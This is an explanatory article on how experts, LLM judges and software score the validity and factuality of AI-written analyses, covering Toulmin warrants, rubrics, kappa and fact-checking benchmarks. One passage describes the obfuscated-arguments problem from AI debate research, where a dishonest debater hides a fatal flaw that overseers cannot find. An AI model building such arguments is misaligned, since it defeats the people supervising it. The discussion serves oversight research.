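# Expert and automated scoring of logical validity in AI-generated analyses

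## What it means to score the validity of an analysis

Large language models now write analyses, which are long texts that argue from evidence to conclusions, such as research reports, policy memos, legal opinions and mathematical proofs. Anyone who wants to act on an analysis needs to check both its factuality, meaning whether the individual claims are true or supported by the sources, and its validity, meaning whether the conclusions follow from what the text offers in support of them. To check validity, an expert or a second language model can read the text and score it, or software can check the argument once someone has translated it into a formal language. All three methods depend on what it takes for a conclusion to follow.

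A fact check and a check of the inference can give opposite results. Suppose a company runs an old and a new system side by side, and an AI writes a memo concluding that the new one is less safe. The memo correctly reports that 9 of last year's 12 incidents involved the new system and that the new system handled 90% of requests, so a fact-checker would pass it. A check of the inference would fail it, because the old system had the other 3 incidents while handling only 10% of requests. If the company received 100,000 requests in the year, the new system had 9 incidents in 90,000 requests, or 1 per 10,000, while the old system had 3 per 10,000.

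### Validity, soundness and inferential support

In logic, an argument consists of premises and the conclusion they are meant to support. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true.

An argument is valid if its premises, when true, would guarantee its conclusion, whether or not anyone should believe that conclusion. This argument is valid: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The following argument is invalid, even though all three of its statements were true during John Paul II's papacy: all popes reside at the Vatican, John Paul II resides at the Vatican, and therefore he is a pope. The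 same premises would fit any other resident of the Vatican. To score this argument correctly, a grader has to set aside the knowledge that John Paul II was a pope.

Machine-written mathematics often reaches correct conclusions through bad reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of ways to check the written reasoning of language models, cites a 2024 test set, ProcessBench. On olympiad-level problems, as many as 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained invalid reasoning. Those solutions came from models of that time, so we can infer little from the figure about the models of late 2026, but it shows why a correct final answer is poor evidence that the steps before it are valid.

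The incident memo is invalid because its premises are true but its conclusion, read as a claim about incidents per request, is false.

Outside mathematics, few analyses aim at validity in this strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) separates arguments whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion from arguments whose premises only make it more likely. The second group includes inductive arguments, which generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones, and abductive arguments, which move from facts to their best explanation, as when a prosecutor argues that the defendant's guilt best explains the evidence. The premises of such arguments give the conclusion inferential support, which is weaker than a guarantee and comes in degrees.

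Inferential support can also disappear when new information arrives, whereas in standard logic a valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added, a property called monotonicity. Someone who knows only that 9 of 12 incidents involved the new system has some reason to suspect it. If they then learn that the new system handled 90% of requests, the same count of incidents becomes evidence in its favour.

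A corrected memo could say that last year's record is some evidence that the new system is safer, but not that it settles the question. If the two systems were equally safe per request, each incident would have a 90% chance of falling on the new system. Assuming the incidents were independent, 9 or fewer of the 12 would still fall on it about 11% of the time. Someone grading inferential support has to distinguish the memo that claims some evidence from the one that claims proof, whereas someone grading strict validity would fail both.

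Philosophers who study everyday arguments have proposed standards better suited to memos and reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a widely used one, which Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair introduced in the 1970s. Under this standard, premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient to warrant accepting it. The incident memo's premises are acceptable, and the number of incidents is relevant to safety, but the premises are not sufficient to warrant accepting the memo's conclusion.

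AI researchers use these words less strictly. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats a model's written reasoning as valid if it is "a sound line of reasoning", which joins two terms that logicians keep apart. It also recommends mechanical checks over judgments of plausibility wherever such checks exist. Lee and Hockenmaier call the field's terminology "highly unstandardized" and draw a clearer distinction. A step is grounded if it is true to the question or the source documents, and valid if it contains no error of inference. Their example is the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the source gives 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If the preceding steps say that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, it is also invalid, because those steps lead to 1955.

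### Unstated premises and warrants

Most written arguments leave some premises unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on informal logic describes a Humane Society co-ordinator who supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties would not deter such people. The argument depends on the unstated premises that penalties should deter and that prison deters better. A reader who thinks punishment should aim at restitution can reject the argument without disputing any stated fact.

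A grader must therefore decide what to read into the text. The usual guide is the principle of charity, which favours the reading that makes the argument as credible as possible, often by adding the weakest premise that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. Charity needs a limit, because any argument becomes valid if the grader adds a premise saying that the conclusion follows from the stated premises. For the incident memo, that premise would be "if these figures are correct, then the new system is less safe". A defender of the memo might instead say that "less safe" only meant "involved in more incidents". The conclusion would then follow, but it would no longer help the company decide which system to keep.

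The philosopher Gerald Massey took a harsher view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on argument recounts. One can prove an argument valid by showing that it fits a valid form, but failing to find such a form doesn't prove it invalid, because a better translation of the text or a richer logic might supply one. "Invalid" is therefore often a harder verdict for a grader to defend than "valid". The incident memo can be shown to be invalid because its premises are true and its conclusion is false, which is impossible in a valid argument. Most disputed analyses can't be shown to be invalid this way, because nobody yet knows whether their conclusions are true.

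The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin offered a different way of breaking down an argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains it with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked what supports the claim, the speaker gives the grounds, which Toulmin first called data: Harry was born in Bermuda. Asked how the grounds support the claim, the speaker states the warrant, a general rule connecting the two: a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier, here "presumably". A rebuttal names circumstances in which the rule would not apply, for instance that both of Harry's parents were foreigners. The sixth element, backing, is whatever justifies the warrant itself, in this case the law on nationality.

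In Toulmin's terms, the incident memo's claim is that the new system is less safe, and its grounds are the two figures. The warrant is unstated but must be something like "the system involved in more incidents is the less safe one". That rule is reasonable when both systems do the same amount of work. Its obvious rebuttal is "unless one of them handles far more requests", and the memo's second figure shows that one does. The memo also has no qualifier. Because the fault is in the warrant, a grader who checks only the figures will miss it.

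Philosophers disagree about what a warrant is. The article on informal logic treats unstated premises as providing the warrant. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) argues that this misses Toulmin's point, because a warrant is a rule for drawing conclusions from premises, not another premise. A rule is general, so a grader can test it on other cases. Under the memo's rule, a hospital that treats nine-tenths of a region's heart patients would also be at fault for having most of the region's heart deaths.

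Hitchcock also argues that there is usually no single warrant for a grader to discover. Someone who says that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal, could be relying on a rule about alcohol in particular or on a rule about anything legal. The grader only has to check whether any rule that would license the step is established. This suits AI-written text because the grader need not ask what the model "had in mind". Critics had objected that grounds and warrants are hard to tell apart in practice. Hitchcock tried the distinction on 50 arguments drawn at random from books in a university library and had no difficulty with 49 of them. This answers the objection well, but one philosopher's success does not establish that two graders would pick the same warrant.

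Toulmin also held that the standards for a good warrant vary by field. In Verheij's account, the rule that a whale is a mammal rests on a system of classification, the rule that a Bermudan is a Briton on statutes, and the rule that a Saudi Arabian is a Muslim on statistics. A grader who doesn't know which kind of backing a field accepts cannot judge the step, even if they are good at logic.

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) used Toulmin's model in a scoring scheme for AI output in *ReportLogic*, a benchmark of reports that language models wrote from web searches. They point out that a report can cite accurate statistics and still not adequately support its central claims. Their scheme scores reports on eight dimensions. Three draw on Toulmin and assess whether the evidence is sufficient and relevant, whether the text makes its warrants explicit and handles causes properly, and whether it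 includes qualifiers and counterpoints. The other five cover matters such as keeping to the question, internal consistency and introducing concepts before using them. An overall score for "logical quality" therefore partly measures organisation, and a well-organised report with a bad inference could score higher than its argument deserves.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

A grader can score one text on its own, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment, or pick the better of two, which it calls pairwise comparison. If two memos both ignore the number of requests, a comparison will still pick one, perhaps for its clearer layout, even though both arguments are flawed. Direct assessment therefore matters most when someone needs to know whether a particular text is good enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives rubric-based grading and educational feedback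 as examples, and notes that grading a single mathematical solution is more sensitive to logical validity and missing steps than open-ended comparison is.

Comparing two responses directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, so that two responses tied 67% of the time. When asked which of two responses was better, the model almost always picked one, and its choices improved. According to the same paper, comparison can also amplify a grader's biases, depending on the task and the prompt.

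To rank many texts by comparison, someone has to combine the verdicts. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the approach back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work of 1927 and notes its main drawback, which is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. A hundred memos make 4,950 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gets by with fewer. It assigns each text a strength and assumes that text A beats text B with probability

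strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B),

then finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts at once. A text with strength 3 should beat a text with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Only the ratios count, however: multiplying every strength by ten changes none of the predictions. The resulting scale has no pass mark, so it cannot show whether even the top-ranked memo reaches a conclusion that follows.

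Graders also differ in how finely they divide the judgment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail. Holistic scoring gives one overall mark. The incident memo might get 6 out of 10, but that number wouldn't show what was wrong. Analytic scoring gives separate marks for separate qualities, so the memo might get full marks for factuality and almost none for inferential support. Atomic scoring reduces each criterion in the rubric (the written list of criteria a grader uses) to a yes-or-no question. One question might be "Does the memo compare incidents per request?", to which the answer is no.

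That question helps only if someone thought to write it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks for testing AI systems, uses expert-written rubrics with 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. On a rubric of 15 equally weighted items, the incident memo could pass 14 and fail the one on which its conclusion depends, for a score of 93%. The weights therefore reflect a judgment, absent from the individual items, about how much the conclusion depends on each one.

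More detailed scoring is not always more dependable either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, matched human scores better when it gave student essays a single overall grade than when it scored six separate traits. The essays scored each way came from different groups of students, so the number of traits may not fully explain the difference.

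### Who does the grading

An expert grader is a person with training in the subject who scores an analysis by reading it. A reliability engineer or a statistician might grade the incident memo, and a lawyer in the relevant field might grade a legal opinion. Published studies use the label more loosely. Zhao and colleagues had three people evaluate each pair of reports and took the majority verdict. They call these graders "trained experts" in one place and "trained annotators" in another. A grader trained only to apply a rubric, and not in the subject of the report, may miss a warrant that specialists would reject.

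An LLM judge is a large language model prompted or trained to score a text. In the simplest case, it receives an analysis and a rubric and returns a score, often with a written explanation.

### Agreement between graders

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by having it score texts that experts have also scored. Suppose an expert and the judge each label the same memos valid or not valid, with these results.

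| | Expert: valid | Expert: not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Judge: not valid | 5% | 25% | 30% |
| Total | 58% | 42% | 100% |

The judge and the expert agree on 53% + 25% = 78% of the memos, but two graders who label at random will also agree often, particularly if both use one label more than the other. The judge labels 70% of the memos "valid" and the expert labels 58% "valid". If their verdicts were independent, they would both choose "valid" on 0.70 × 0.58 = 40.6% of the memos and "not valid" on 0.30 × 0.42 = 12.6%, so they would agree on 53.2% by chance.

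Kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.532) ÷ (1 − 0.532) = 0.53.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that labelled every memo valid would agree with this expert 58% of the time but have a kappa of 0. Kappa does not show which grader is more lenient. In the table, the judge is more lenient, because it passes 17% of memos that the expert rejects and rejects only 5% that the expert passes. Kucia and colleagues report this difference in leniency separately, as the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores.

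Kappa also measures reliability among human graders, or how closely independent scorings of the same text agree. In the *ReportLogic* study, people who compared reports without a rubric agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37 (in a version of the statistic for more than two graders). With a rubric that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had tailored to each pair of reports, agreement rose to 82% and kappa to 0.71. The percentages alone understate the improvement, because these figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 53% to about 37%. Chance agreement falls in this way when graders spread their verdicts more evenly over the available options.

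For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as more serious than one between 4 and 5. Graders can agree often and still have low accuracy, which is how often their scores are right. For example, an expert and a judge who both overlook the request figure in the incident memo will wrongly agree that its conclusion follows.

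## Why an inference is harder to check than a fact

Most software for checking the facts in long texts splits the text into claims, retrieves sources, compares each claim with the sources, and counts how many claims pass. The incident memo would pass this kind of check, even though its conclusion is wrong.

### A fact-check, step by step

SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, are typical examples. SAFE breaks a response into short "atomic" facts, runs repeated Google searches on them, and judges from the search snippets whether each fact has support (Huang, Ribeiro et al., *DeepFact*, 2026). In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that earlier tools assumed a source could prove or disprove every claim, which is untrue of texts that also contain opinions or advice. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster version,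 each such claim describes a "single event or state", with any details of time and place the reader needs to identify it.

Suppose such a checker searches the company's records instead of the web. From the incident memo it would extract three claims:

1. The company had 12 incidents last year.
2. Nine of them involved the new system.
3. The new system handled 90% of requests.

The incident log supports claims 1 and 2, and the traffic log supports claim 3. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which ran VeriScore with GPT-5, gives the formulas for the count. Precision is the share of claims that the sources support:

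precision = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 3 = 1.

A text could get perfect precision by making one safe claim, so VeriScore also measures recall. This compares the number of supported claims with K, the median number that models' responses in the same domain contain. The final score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If K is 6, the memo's recall is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The author could raise the F1 to 1 by adding three true sentences about when the company bought each system, but this would not improve the argument.

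A second memo might report the same figures and correctly conclude that last year's record favours the new system. The checker would extract the same three claims from it and give it the same score. The memos differ only in the inference drawn from the figures, and the checker loses that difference when it splits the text into claims that each have to make sense on their own.

A checker could also extract the conclusion as a fourth claim. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fact-checking agent that searches the web for evidence on each statement and labels it right, wrong or unknown. The factual score is the share of statements labelled right. If an agent of this kind relied only on statements in the company's records, it would find no statement about which system is safer. It would label the conclusion "unknown" and give both this memo and the correct one 75%.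 An agent that also calculated the incident rates would catch the error, but it would then be grading an inference.

Wang and colleagues ran their agent, which used GPT-5-mini, on 900 reports that nine commercial deep research systems wrote in 2025. Such systems search the web and write up what they find. The share of statements labelled right ranged from 59% to 82%. For all nine systems, the agent labelled more statements "unknown" than "wrong", so most of the statements that failed were ones it had found too little evidence to judge.

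### Where the difficulty comes from

An inference often has no source to check it against. If an analysis reports nine incidents, anyone can confirm the number by counting entries in a log, but the log doesn't record what those incidents imply about safety. People usually commission an analysis because they want a conclusion that nobody has written down yet, so the more original the analysis is, the less searching helps. Even when a source agrees with the conclusion, the reasons given in the text may not support it.

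Software also misses unstated warrants, including the memo's, because it can extract only claims that appear in the text. A grader needs to know the subject to find and test a warrant. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEER*, a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, that LLM judges can miss subtle logical leaps because they lack this knowledge.

The premises of a conclusion may also be many pages away from it. To check claims that carry no citation of their own, Han and colleagues had a language model find the earlier sentence that each claim relied on and apply that sentence's citations to the claim. They tested this on 131 claims whose supporting citations were elsewhere in the report. About 71% of the citations the model picked were correct, and it found about 74% of the correct ones. Collecting every citation in a wide window around the claim found 93% of the correct ones, but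 only 56% of the citations collected were correct. Finding all the premises that a conclusion needs is harder. Human evaluators extracted 728 claims from two reports, an average of 364 each. A report with 364 claims has 66,066 pairs of claims that might be relevant to each other, and many conclusions depend on more than two claims.

A grader can check how many incidents a log contains without knowing what the analysis is for, but needs to know its purpose to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. A manager choosing which system to inspect first could reasonably act on last year's incident record, but a regulator deciding whether to certify a new system would probably want more evidence.

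An error of inference can also make later conclusions wrong. If one of a report's 40 claims is a false figure that no other claim depends on, a factual score of 97.5% describes the report fairly. But if the memo's faulty step leads the company to move all its requests to the old system, the recommendation is wrong too. At last year's rates, the old system would have 30 incidents per 100,000 requests, compared with 12 for the two systems together.

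### Small error rates in long arguments

The longer an argument is, the more a grader's small errors matter. Suppose a grader judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of judging all 30 steps of an argument correctly is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or 21%. At 99% accuracy per step the chance is 74%, and a 90% chance would take about 99.65% accuracy per step. In practice errors are rarely independent. A grader who misunderstands a concept will tend to misjudge every step that uses it. When errors cluster in this way, more arguments contain none at all, so the true chance would be higher than 21%.

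A 5% error rate matters far less in fact-checking, where the result is a proportion, than in grading an argument, where rejecting one step fails the whole argument. Given 30 true claims, a fact-checker that is right 95% of the time would reject 1.5 of them on average and report a score of about 95%, close to the true 100%. A grader with the same accuracy would also reject an average of 1.5 steps in a valid 30-step argument, and would fail 79% of such arguments. If exactly one of the 30 steps were bad, the grader would catch it 95% of the time but would also reject 1.45 good steps on average, so only about 40% of the grader's objections would be correct.

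Sometimes nobody can find the bad step in an argument, even when they know there is one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It arose in tests of debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems in which two debaters defend different answers and a human judge decides between them. The method relies on an honest debater being able to point out the flaw in a dishonest opponent's case. But in tests with human debaters, the dishonest side could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find.

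Suppose a 30-step derivation concludes that a machine produces more energy than it uses. A physicist knows that the conclusion is false, because it violates the conservation of energy, so at least one step must be wrong. But if only one step is wrong and the physicist has no idea which, each step has only a 1-in-30 chance of being the wrong one. Asked about each step in turn, the physicist has to say that it is probably fine. A judge who knows no physics would hear much the same answers if the derivation were correct and the physicist were bluffing.

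Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and they thought the problem might also limit methods that break a question into parts and check each part. Prover-estimator debate, a later version of debate, has formal proofs about when it works, but researchers disagree about how much of the problem it removes. The problem also affects anyone who grades analyses. Requiring graders to name the faulty step guards against vague criticism, but it allows obfuscated arguments to pass. To reject one, a grader needs independent evidence that the conclusion is false, which may not exist for a new analysis.

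### Facts in research reports are hard to check too

However, facts can also be very hard to check. A claim in a research report may depend on several technical papers, and in a pilot study Huang and colleagues found that verifying a single difficult claim could take hours.

They then tested how well experts do it by recruiting PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health, each with at least one first-author paper in the area they would be checking. The students proposed research questions in their specialities, and three deep research systems, running OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-32B, wrote reports to answer them. Each student checked the three reports they felt most confident about.

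The test set had 621 claims, including 143 hidden test claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. They had made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the reports, for example by swapping the findings of two papers. The other 23 were true, narrow claims with a citation. The students knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Working without AI verdicts, they labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence.

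The experts' score of 60.8% mostly reflects how often they overlooked planted errors. If the only labels are "supported" and "unsupported", marking every hidden claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The experts caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the true claims they got right. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different, because only 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered were unsupported.

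The experts did much better when they audited the verdicts of AI agents, using a procedure Huang and colleagues call audit-then-score. An agent labels every claim and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the current answer key. An auditor, here the expert, compares the agent's explanation with the existing one and changes the key only if the agent's is stronger. The agent is then scored against the revised key. The experts went through three rounds of this with increasingly strong agents. The last two rounds used DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built.

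| Round | Agent audited | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues also break down how the verdicts changed, with totals that match the first round of audits. In 22.4% of cases, the expert had been wrong and adopted the agent's correct answer. In 13.3%, the expert kept a correct answer when the agent was wrong, and in 2.8%, the expert gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In another 11.2%, both were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these cases. Any procedure that starts from disagreements has this weakness, because it cannot find mistakes that both sides share.

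About a month later, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and how they had made them. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels. They could recognise almost every error once someone had pointed it out, including the many they had missed.

The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, including work by the researchers' own annotators. The recruited experts earned an average of about $30 an hour, so 400 hours at that rate would cost $12,000. On the test set, the three audit rounds together took about a third of the experts' time.

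Older fact-checkers did badly on the final answer key. Using GPT-4.1 (April 2025), VeriScore was right on 52.5% of claims, FactCheck-GPT on 55.0%, SAFE on 55.9% and FIRE on 58.5%. Roughly 59% of the test claims were supported, so a program that approved every claim would have done about as well as FIRE. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims. Tools like it look for a snippet that confirms the claim, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread through a whole document.

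DeepFact-Eval reads the full report for context, retrieves whole documents, generates follow-up questions about each one, and searches again if the evidence is thin. It was right on 83.4% of claims with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the experts had revised the answer key partly by auditing its verdicts. But no other tool beat it on the hidden claims, whose labels the researchers had fixed in advance. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, or $348 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim, or $63 for the same report, but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

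A smaller test also suggests that human labels are an unreliable standard for facts. The agent built by Wang and colleagues agreed with experts on 73% of 80 statements. When a human expert re-examined 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2, the expert found the agent right in 70% of them. That help may have biased the result, since one language model could make the same mistakes as another.

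### Are these claims hard because they contain inferences?

Many of the "facts" in *DeepFact* are partly inferences. *DeepFact* allows a source to support a claim directly or through inference, but any inference must be "transparent and logically valid". Its list of factual errors includes inferring causation from correlation, introducing an unjustified premise, and drawing a general conclusion from one small study. The list also includes base-rate neglect, which is similar to the mistake in the incident memo. Its example is a report that emphasizes a 50% gain over a baseline of almost nothing.

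One report in the study called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to a type of scheduling problem. The expert marked this "inconclusive" because recent reviews praised the method but few studies had compared it directly with the alternatives. The claim is worded like a fact, but no single source could settle it. A checker has to judge whether the literature as a whole justifies the word "most".

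Other claims were hard to check for reasons that would apply even to simple facts. One planted error changed "about one per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in 300. Spotting that takes patience and the right paper, but little reasoning. In the pilot study, annotators also lost focus as they worked through long reports, and they became slower and less accurate when a topic was even slightly outside their speciality.

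The experts' 60.8% covers all these kinds of error, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from inference. A better test would be to plant lookup errors and reasoning errors in the same reports and score them separately. The poor results of the snippet-based tools suggest that inference adds to the difficulty, since those tools perform worst when checking requires combining evidence from several places.

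DeepFact-Eval compares a claim with the outside literature, not with the report's own premises, so even a perfect claim-checker of this kind would not test validity. It would correctly mark the conclusion that John Paul II was a pope as true, even if the report's argument for it were invalid.

### Scoring facts and reasoning separately

*DEER* gives the two jobs to different graders. It sets 50 report-writing tasks in 13 subjects and scores each report on seven dimensions. Software scores the two dimensions that concern outside information by checking claims against the report's cited sources. An LLM judge scores the other five using a 101-item rubric. One of these five, analytical soundness, covers calculation and reasoning. One of its criteria requires major claims to follow from the facts, data and assumptions already presented, "without skipped steps or unsupported leaps".

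The claim-checker first sorts claims into six types. It verifies claims that have their own citation and claims that rely on a citation elsewhere in the report. It doesn't verify summaries, general knowledge, the author's own results, or claims with no identifiable source. Whether it checks a conclusion therefore depends on how it classifies that conclusion. If the incident memo cited the two logs, the checker could treat its conclusion as relying on those citations. It would then check whether the logs state or clearly imply that the new system is less safe, which is close to grading the inference. If it treated the conclusion as the author's own finding, it would skip it.

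The two kinds of score can move in different directions. This table shows scores out of 10 for three models that wrote reports with and without web search. GPT-5.2 was the judge and GPT-5-mini checked the claims.

| Model | Search | Analytical soundness | Information integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.18 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 6.08 | 5.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 5.48 | 2.27 |
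| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 5.13 | 7.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 5.33 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 4.34 | 5.22 |

Search greatly improved information integrity, which measures how factual and well sourced the claims are. Part of that gain is automatic, because a model without search has trouble citing pages that a checker can open. Analytical soundness fell for all three models, though only slightly for GPT-5.2, and a single combined score would have hidden this decline. Han and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of outside material can make an argument's structure less clear.

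Experts wrote guidance for each task to help the judge with specialist subjects. One task is to state when a standard algorithm for planning a series of decisions converges on the best answer at a guaranteed rate. According to the guidance, rewards must be bounded and future rewards discounted, but rewards can be positive or negative. A judge without this information might accept a report that got the condition wrong. The researchers tested the guidance with five LLM judges from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on 45 reports that two experts had also rated. With the detailed rubric alone, the average correlation between the judges' scores and the experts' was 0.62. Adding the guidance raised it to 0.75, compared with 0.81 between the two experts. The whole automated evaluation cost about $0.50 to $1.00 per report.

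The researchers could test the claim-checker more directly than the judge. Two people independently labeled whether cited sources supported 100 claims, reached a kappa of 0.80, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Only five of the claims were unsupported, so the researchers made more by altering supported ones. On this larger set, the low-cost version of the checker was right 88.5% of the time. The researchers had no such labels for the reasoning. The experts had rated only the overall quality of each report, so the correlation of 0.75 doesn't show whether the judges can tell a valid argument from an invalid one.

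## The case for expert human graders

Supporters of expert grading argue that a grader needs subject knowledge to supply and test an analysis's unstated warrants. They add that experts' scores agree closely enough to be useful, even on questions whose answers the experts dispute, and that automated graders still do measurably worse. If all of this is true, anyone who has to rely on an analysis should have an expert grade it, or at least check an automated grader against experts. The claim about automated graders is the most likely to go out of date, because newer models have been closing the gap.

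### Knowing which rule applies

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam. In the written part, they have two hours to draft a judgment from the facts of a case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, take the 2025 exam. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings. The official examiners graded the three judgments. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also graded them, with marking criteria and the correct answers in its prompt. Each cell below gives the examiners' mark followed by GPT-4o's.

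| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Factual analysis (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logic flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

A candidate needs 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The examiners failed all three judgments, while GPT-4o scored all three well above 50. GPT-4o's totals were also within 5 points of each other, whereas the examiners' totals spanned 29 points.

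The row for logic is less informative than it sounds, because GPT-4o's instructions described that criterion as the precision, clarity and enforceability of the final ruling. The row for factual analysis comes closer to measuring validity, because GPT-4o had to judge whether the decision was "a direct and justified consequence" of the analysis. On that criterion, GPT-4o gave at least 19 points more than the examiners each time.

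GPT-4o's comments on Bielik's judgment show how its scoring could be so generous. The case concerned a bidder with incomplete paperwork. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) of the procurement law required the buyer to ask for the missing documents before rejecting the bid. Bielik's judgment relied instead on Article 107(3), which concerns when a bidder may not add to its documents. In Toulmin's terms, the legal provision is the warrant that connects the facts to the ruling, and Bielik used the wrong one. GPT-4o called this "a minor discrepancy" and took off 2 points out of 30, while the examiners gave Bielik no points for its use of the law. All three judgments also got the size of the judging panel wrong. The answer key covered this point, but GPT-4o's published comments never mention it.

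One objection is that experts can write their knowledge down once and let a machine apply it. Written guidance from experts brought LLM judges closer to expert scores on the *DEER* benchmark. In the Polish exam, an answer key was not enough, but Karp and colleagues tested only one judge, and a newer model might have made better use of the key. Someone also has to write the key, which is easier for an exam question with a settled answer than for a new analysis whose author may argue in a way nobody anticipated.

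The study covers only three texts and one set of official marks, so it can't show whether a second committee would have agreed with the first. The examiners also knew that AI had written the judgments. They said this didn't bias them because the work was so much worse than that of human candidates, but graders are poor judges of their own bias. They also admitted that the judgments had looked legally correct at first glance, so their expertise helped only once they read closely.

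### Grading arguments when the answer is in dispute

Unlike the Polish exam, many analyses address questions that have no official answers, and it is less obvious that experts could agree on how to grade them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (dated September 2025, but first put online in July 2026). They used what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. These questions have no accessible correct answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments.

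The researchers' main idea is that people can agree about an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. Suppose someone defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. One critic replies that our intuitions about some cases depend on more than consequences. Another replies that the theory has problems when amounts of well-being are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents could agree that the first objection challenges something more central and that the second is harder to dispute. They could also agree that the second hardly matters if the defender was discussing only finite cases.

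The dataset pairs texts, called positions, with critiques that try to refute them. It has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, scoring critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes when the texts were short.

| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
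|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique states is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one objection |
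| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise well made |

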